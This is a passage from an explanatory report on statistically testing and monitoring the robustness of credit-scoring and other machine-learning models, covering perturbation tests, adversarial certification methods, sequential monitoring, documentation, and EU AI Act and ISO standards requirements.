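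The study reports results by bin. A lender that prefers a single number could average the drop in accuracy across applicants, giving easy cases more weight. If noise lowers accuracy by four points on the easy half of applicants and not at all on the hard half, the ordinary average drop is two points. Counting each easy case three times raises it to three. The weighted average doesn't estimate how much accuracy the lender would lose on its actual applicants, and the lender must use judgment to choose the weights.

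Estimating difficulty also requires results from many models. Fabra-Boluda and colleagues recommend at least 10 to 20 models for every case and used up to 2,000 sets of results per dataset, taken from a public website. A lender with private data would have to train the extra models itself.

### Combinations of errors

Perturbing one input at a time helps locate a problem, but it misses failures that require two errors at once. Suppose a model refuses applicants only if their income is below 30,000 and their debt is above 15,000. For an applicant with an income of 31,000 and a debt of 14,500, an error of 2,000 in either figure alone doesn't change the decision. If income is understated and debt is overstated by that amount, the model refuses the applicant. Adding noise to all inputs at once can produce such combinations, but they have little effect on the average if they are rare.

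Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, describe a system that runs the smaller combinations and predicts the rest. With three kinds of perturbation, each at five strengths or absent, there are 216 possible tests:

| Perturbations applied together | Number of tests | How TestifAI gets the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Runs it |
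| One | 15 | Runs them |
| Two | 75 | Runs them |
| Three | 125 | Predicts them |

The researchers first consider a simple rule for perturbations that act independently: multiply the accuracies. If three perturbations applied separately leave the model 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, the rule predicts 50.4% accuracy for all three together. The rule works badly for a model that makes many mistakes on clean data, because it counts those mistakes three times. For a model with 82.2% accuracy on clean data, it would predict 56% even if none of the three perturbations did any harm. Multiplying the shares of clean accuracy retained under each perturbation would avoid this.

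TestifAI's actual predictions come from a random forest, which learns from the smaller tests how often the model is right at each combination of perturbation strengths. Arif and colleagues tried it on four image tasks, including driving scenes and traffic signs, and on judging whether two questions have the same meaning. The models' accuracy fell further and varied more as more perturbations were combined. Averaged over groups of tests, the predicted accuracy was mostly close to the true accuracy. The largest error was 0.109, in the group where all three perturbations were at medium strength or above. TestifAI needed 58% to 83% fewer model predictions than running every test.

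An error of 0.109 is too large to tell whether a drop is below a margin of 0.05. The direction of the error is also unclear, because the researchers define it as predicted minus true accuracy but describe positive errors as too pessimistic. It therefore seems best to use the system to find suspicious combinations and then test those in full. The system can also miss a failure that appears only when three perturbations coincide, because it learns from single perturbations and pairs. The researchers found that adding some three-way tests improved the predictions.

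A lender's model usually runs much faster than an image classifier, so the lender could run all 216 tests. But with 20 inputs at five strengths each, there are 4,750 pairs and 142,500 three-way combinations. Running the pairs and predicting the rest would save a lot of time, although Arif and colleagues did not test the method on tabular data.

### Deliberately chosen errors

Random errors partly cancel, but someone who chooses the errors can make them all push the prediction the same way. In a linear model with p unrelated inputs of equal weight, independent random errors with a standard deviation of b typically change the prediction by √p × b × the weight. Chosen errors of size b can change it by p × b × the weight, which is √p times as much. That is 5 times as much with 25 inputs, and about 55 times with the 3,072 numbers in a small color photo. A good average under random noise is therefore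 weak evidence that a model can withstand deliberately chosen errors, especially for images.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PROSAC*, offer a statistical guarantee for this situation. The risk they measure is the share of cases that the model gets right on the original input and wrong after an attack, meaning a procedure that searches for a damaging change of limited size. Two numbers define the guarantee:

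- α is the highest risk that the user will tolerate
- ζ is the highest acceptable chance of certifying a model whose risk is above α.

The test needs a calibration set, a random sample of labelled cases that weren't used to train the model. An attack has settings, such as how long it searches, and the user can't know which ones an attacker would choose. The null hypothesis is therefore that the risk exceeds α for at least one setting. The analyst calculates a p-value for each setting and certifies the model if the largest is at most ζ. This needs no correction for multiple tests, just as when a model has to pass under every perturbation.

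If the attack succeeds on r of n cases, the p-value for one setting is the smaller of these two numbers:

exp(−n × [R × ln(R / α) + (1 − R) × ln((1 − R) / (1 − α))]), where R = r / n

e × (probability of at most r successes in n cases if the true risk is α)

The researchers used 1,000 photos, with α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05. The model passes if no setting damages more than 80 of the 1,000 predictions. An ordinary binomial test, which leaves out the factor e, would allow up to 84 and still be valid here because each attack either succeeds or fails.

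The printed formula needs its first number set to 1 when R is above α. Otherwise, a model that loses 300 of 1,000 predictions gets a p-value of almost zero and passes the test. The published p-values rise as the attacks get stronger, so the researchers' software presumably handles this correctly.

Trying every setting can take too long, so PROSAC uses earlier results to choose which setting to try next. Feng and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the cutoff is somewhat stricter than ζ and the p-value changes smoothly from one setting to another. They tested nine image models, and larger ones generally did better than smaller ones of the same type.

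The certificate covers one type of attack with a fixed limit on the size of the change. A different attack might do more damage. The test also controls only the chance of certifying an unsafe model, so a safe one may fail, particularly when the calibration set is small. Because the risk is an average over cases, it could be below 10% even if the attack works on nearly everyone in a small group.

### Guarantees for random errors

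*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) proposes tower robustness, the probability that a model is right about a randomly chosen point near a randomly chosen case. This is the model's expected accuracy under random noise, so it has the same weakness as any other average. All three rows of the earlier table have a tower robustness of 98%.

Their method first tests each case separately, which reveals more than an average. It draws random points near the case and counts how many the model gets wrong. The null hypothesis is that the true share of wrong predictions is above κ, and the p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the share were exactly κ. With κ = 0.10 and a significance level of 10%, a case passes if the model is right on all 22 draws. With κ = 0.01 and a significance level of 5%, a case needs 299 draws without an error to pass.

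Q, the share of cases that pass, can reveal failures that the average misses. With κ = 0.10 and enough draws, nearly all applicants pass in the first row of the table, but a tenth fail in the second.

Mu and Lim then convert Q into a lower bound on tower robustness. If a is the error rate of the test for each case,

lower bound = (1 − κ) × (Q − a) / (1 + a)

With the default values of 0.10 for both κ and a, even a model that passes on every case gets a bound of only 0.74. This is partly due to a sign error in the derivation: the denominator should be 1 − a, which raises the bound to 0.90. The printed bound is still safe to use but lower than necessary. On a standard set of small photos, the best of six models reached a bound of just over 0.906, which the printed formula can give only with stricter values of κ and a.

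The bound also treats Q as known, although the analyst has to estimate it from a sample. A simpler method is to draw one random point near each of 10,000 cases and calculate the model's accuracy on those points. If the accuracy is 95%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points and the lower confidence bound is 94.6%.

### The chance that one prediction changes

A lender may also want to know how much it can rely on its decision about a particular applicant. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, calculate the probability that a prediction stays the same under errors that could naturally occur in that case. The analyst describes the likely errors, draws many altered versions of the case, and counts how often the prediction changes. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers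 against natural distortions* (2022) extends the measure to models built from decision trees.

Scher and Trügler give the example of an insurer whose model has rejected a customer. If the customer objects, the insurer could show that small errors in the data would not have changed the decision. It could also send the least stable cases to a person for review. A stable decision can still be wrong, whichever measure of stability is used.

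They also tried the method on a neural network that predicts poor visibility at Graz airport in Austria from ten weather variables. The weather data included ten alternative versions for each hour, which gave a realistic estimate of the errors and how they were related. Many predictions had almost no chance of changing, and none had more than a 50% chance.

With 10,000 draws, the standard error of the estimated probability is at most 0.005, whether the model has ten inputs or ten thousand. The rapid growth in the number of possible changes therefore matters less than the researchers suggest when they say that the method suits only models with few inputs. But realistic errors are harder to describe for thousands of inputs, and a failure that occurs once in a million draws will probably not show up.

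### When the average is the right measure

If nobody is choosing the errors, the worst possible error may matter little in practice. Suppose a deliberate search could find a certain failure in seconds, but natural errors cause it only once in a million decisions. A lender that makes 10,000 decisions a year would see it once a century on average.

Scher and Trügler make a related argument against measuring robustness by the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction. Suppose one applicant's income is above the lender's minimum by one standard deviation of the usual error, and no other input could change the decision. The decision has an 84% chance of staying the same. A second applicant is equally close to the income minimum and is also one standard deviation below a separate maximum on debt. If the two errors are independent, the chance falls to 71%. The nearest input that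 changes the decision is equally far away for both applicants, but accidental errors are more likely to change the decision for the second.

The average over realistic errors is therefore the right quantity for estimating how much wrong data will cost the lender in a year, provided the assumed errors resemble the real ones and mistakes about different applicants cost about the same. It doesn't show whether the self-employed bear most of that cost. It is also unsuitable when applicants choose the errors. An applicant who earns 29,000 and knows the limit is 30,000 has a reason to report 30,500, so such errors will cluster where they change the decision.

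## Repeating the test on a deployed model and documenting it

Suppose the lender starts using its model in January and counts applicants as defaulters if they default within twelve months. It will not have complete outcomes for the January applicants until the following January. By then the applicants, the quality of their records and the model may all have changed.

### Scores that can and cannot wait

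The lender can immediately calculate prediction-stability scores such as RGR for this month's applicants and check whether their incomes and debts still look like those in the original test sample. It can calculate the AUC, the squared error and the performance drop only once the outcomes are known.

Early outcomes are a poor substitute for final ones because, after three months, many of the people who will default have not yet done so. If the lender counts them as repayers, it will treat some correct predictions of high risk as mistakes.

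The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. The new test sample therefore contains only applicants the model accepted, and noise can change their decisions only from accept to refuse. The lender can't see how often an error would make it accept someone who then defaults. It could find out by accepting a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, but some of those loans would lose money.

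The lender can still limit how large the drop in accuracy could be without knowing outcomes, because accuracy can't fall by more than the share of decisions that the noise changes. In the earlier example, noise changed 62 of 1,000 decisions, so the drop could have been as large as 0.062, which is above the margin of 0.05, and the lender needed the outcomes. If noise changed 30 of 1,000 recent decisions, the upper bound on the share would be about 0.039, and the drop would be within the margin whatever the outcomes were. This check can't detect whether the model has become less accurate on unperturbed inputs.

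Another kind of test changes the input in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction, if it moves at all. For example, adding a late payment to an applicant's record should not lower the predicted risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) includes such tests in ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. In its example, the tester adds a positive phrase to a text, and a system that judges the text's tone should not become much less confident that the text is positive.

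### When to retest

A calendar is a reasonable basis for routine tests, but some events call for a retest right away.

| Event | What the lender can test at once | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Full test on past cases that the new model has not seen | Nothing |
| New software, hardware or numerical precision | Original test sample with the original seeds, which should give almost identical scores | Nothing |
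| New data source or change in the data pipeline | Size and type of the new input errors, then a full test on past cases with matching perturbations | Performance on applicants from the new source |
| Drift in the inputs | Prediction stability on recent applicants | Performance on recent applicants |
| A new batch of complete outcomes | Full test on those applicants | Nothing |

If the lender retrains the model on all its completed loans, the old test sample becomes training data, so the lender has to set aside some new cases each time it retrains.

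ISO's draft would require users to collect representative data regularly and apply the same thresholds as before deployment, with the frequency depending on risk. A model that keeps learning in use would need testing on both new and old data. ISO also recommends a final test when a model is retired, because the record of how its robustness changed can help in designing its successor.

### False alarms over time

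Suppose the lender tests a fresh group of applicants every month and raises an alarm if the drop is significantly above its margin at the 5% level. If the true drop is exactly at the margin, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in twelve independent tests is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

If a model is tested monthly at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% after one year and 71% after two. These figures are the worst case, because a model whose true drop is well below the margin will cause fewer false alarms. Tests that share applicants, such as monthly tests on the latest twelve months of completed loans, are not independent. Their chance of at least one false alarm over a year is lower than 46% but can still be well above 5%.

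The simplest remedy is again the Bonferroni correction. Testing at 0.05 / 12, or about 0.0042, keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year just below 5%, but it slows detection. If a test at the 5% level would detect a certain deterioration 80% of the time, a test at the stricter level would detect it only 44% of the time. The chance of detecting it within three months is still 82%. To detect it 80% of the time in a single month, the lender would need about twice as many applicants.

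A sequential test allows the lender to look at the results as often as it likes. One version adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the lender tolerates noise that changes 6% of decisions and wants to know if the share rises to 9%. It starts a running score at 1, perturbs each new applicant's inputs once, and multiplies the score by

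0.09 / 0.06 = 1.5 if the decision changes

0.91 / 0.94 = 0.968 if it stays the same

The lender raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If applicants are independent and the true share is 6% or less, the chance of an alarm is at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the monitoring goes on. If the share is 9% from the start, the alarm comes after about 450 applicants on average. The lender can run this version without outcomes. Once outcomes arrive, it can monitor the share of predictions that change from right to wrong in the same way.

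The method is slow to detect a problem that starts late. After 2,000 applicants at 6%, the score will typically have fallen to about 0.000004, and a rise to 9% would then take about 2,200 more applicants to detect. The lender can restart the score at 1 every year and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each year. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This detects late problems much faster, but it will eventually give a false alarm, so the lender has to set the alarm level high enough to make false alarms rare.

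Requiring the model to pass the non-inferiority test every month creates the opposite problem, because even a good model will probably not pass at least once a year. A single inconclusive month is rarely a reason to withdraw the model.

### What to record

Another person with access to the model and the data should be able to repeat the test using only the report. The entries below are for an invented test of the lender's model.

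| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 7.2, with a checksum of the model file |
| Test sample | 1,000 applicants from 2025, outcome is default within 12 months, with the selection rules and a checksum of the data file |
| Perturbation method | Independent normal noise on income and debt, negative values set to 0 |
| Perturbation strength | 5% of each variable's standard deviation in the test sample |
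| Seeds and software | Seed 4127, with the version of every package |
| Numbers of draws | 20 noisy copies, 10,000 bootstrap redraws |
| Score | Drop in accuracy, averaged over the copies: 0.018 |
| Interval | 0.010 to 0.026, with a 5% error rate at each end |
| Criterion | Pass if the upper bound is below 0.05, fixed on March 3, before any perturbed scores existed |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code almost certainly changes. Lenders usually can't publish loan records, but an auditor can use a checksum to confirm that the lender has supplied the same data it used in the test.

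The report should include the formula or code for a score as well as its name, because safeai's version of RGR gives different values from the published formula. It should also list every perturbation the lender tried, including those it left out of the final decision, so that readers can adjust for multiple tests.

With the same seed and software, the second person should get the same numbers. The test is then worth running again with a new seed. If the verdict changes, the lender used too few copies or the result was very close to the margin.

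### A certificate with an expiry date

Sokolov and colleagues propose putting much of this information into an "uncertainty certificate", modeled on the calibration certificates that accompany measuring instruments. The certificate is a dated, machine-readable file that identifies the model, the software version, the dataset and the test sample. It gives the estimates of accuracy, explainability and robustness, the covariances between them, and the combined compliance score with its confidence interval. It also records the method, including the bootstrap settings, the seed and the kind of perturbation.

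The issuer signs the certificate digitally, so that anyone can detect later changes to the file, and sets a date by which someone must repeat the measurement. The researchers' example certifies the simulated checks on an AI agent with a score of 0.808 and sets that date ninety days after issue. The certificate also records the narrower interval that results from ignoring the correlation between the two checks.

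The certificate in the example contains no threshold, so each organization that receives it applies its own. This is convenient when users with different risk tolerances rely on the same model. But the certificate can't show whether a user chose the threshold before seeing the score, so a lender would need a separate dated record of its threshold.

Sokolov and colleagues give no reason for choosing ninety days. If a lender's outcomes take a year, a new certificate every ninety days would have to rely partly on old outcomes. Running four tests a year at the 5% level would also carry up to a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. An expiry date is still useful as an upper limit because it prevents a bank from citing a three-year-old test. A retrained model needs a new certificate even if the old one hasn't expired. The signature shows only that nobody has altered the record, so a badly designed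 test can still have a valid signature.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers may use backup systems or fail-safe plans to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later training.

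Article 15 gives no figure for an appropriate level. As EU AI Regulation Decoded explains in *What Article 15 actually asks for*, the provider has to set one through the risk management that Article 9 requires, which includes testing against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds. The newsletter also advises providers to declare only metrics they can remeasure on a schedule, because any later decline becomes a documented departure from what they declared.

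Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the robustness requirement is underspecified. Article 15 sets general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptable limits, so a provider can't tell what it has to demonstrate. They say a provider first has to decide which aspect of performance should stay stable and which perturbations the model should withstand, and that both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They want general standards for shared principles, field-specific standards that identify the relevant risks, and a repository that providers can update with new test methods.

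The criticism seems right, though a single legal threshold would not solve the problem. Robustness measures can give very different results for the same model, as they did for the salary model, so a fixed threshold would let providers choose whichever measure suited them. A standard for credit scoring could more usefully describe the common errors in income records and explain how to derive a margin from the cost of wrong decisions.

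AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, offers more practical help in a non-binding guide revised on December 10, 2025. The agency distinguishes several properties that a provider might test, including stability, sensitivity and relevance (how much each input influences the output). It also emphasizes that a system must be able to stop safely if the provider can't guarantee its robustness.

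One of its examples is a system that detects false reports. The risk analysis found that particular words might cause the system to classify a true report as false, so that nobody would deal with it properly. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly replaces 5% of the words in each with words from a broad Spanish list, and checks how the output varies. The 5% is the strength of the perturbation, not a limit on acceptable errors. Random replacement can change a report's meaning, for example by removing "not", and a different output may then be correct.

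AESIA notes that such local tests offer guarantees only for the cases tested, and recommends making them as extensive as possible. It says sensitivity usually has a numerical limit on how much the output may vary, but its definition doesn't specify the number.

### Delayed rules and unfinished standards

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act and postpones the high-risk rules.

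The Omnibus is now law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Council of the EU gave its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The high-risk rules will apply to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The Omnibus sets no numerical threshold for robustness.

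By October 2026, only one of the requested harmonised standards had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. The guide from Spain's AESIA described the draft standard prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness, but a lender that looks up that number today will find a draft on transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Robustness has moved to a new Part 5, and Part 4 covers accuracy. Work on both parts began only on August 4, 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

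The international ISO/IEC 24029 series is more advanced, but it covers only neural networks, so a lender with boosted trees falls outside its scope.

| Part | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of assessment methods | Technical report from 2021, adopted in Europe in December 2023 |
| 2 | Formal methods, which prove a property mathematically | Published in August 2023 |
| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft from December 2025, not yet published as a standard |

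ISO lists Part 3 as under development, with voting on the draft closed. The draft sets no numerical threshold, so users have to choose one before the assessment and justify it from the task, the context of use and existing good practice. They also have to test meaningful combinations of perturbations and, where possible, each perturbation separately.

The draft counts a system as robust if the measured performance drop is below the threshold, with no allowance for sampling error. A lender can avoid this weakness and still follow the draft by requiring the upper bound on the drop to be below the threshold, since any model that passes this stricter test also passes the draft's.
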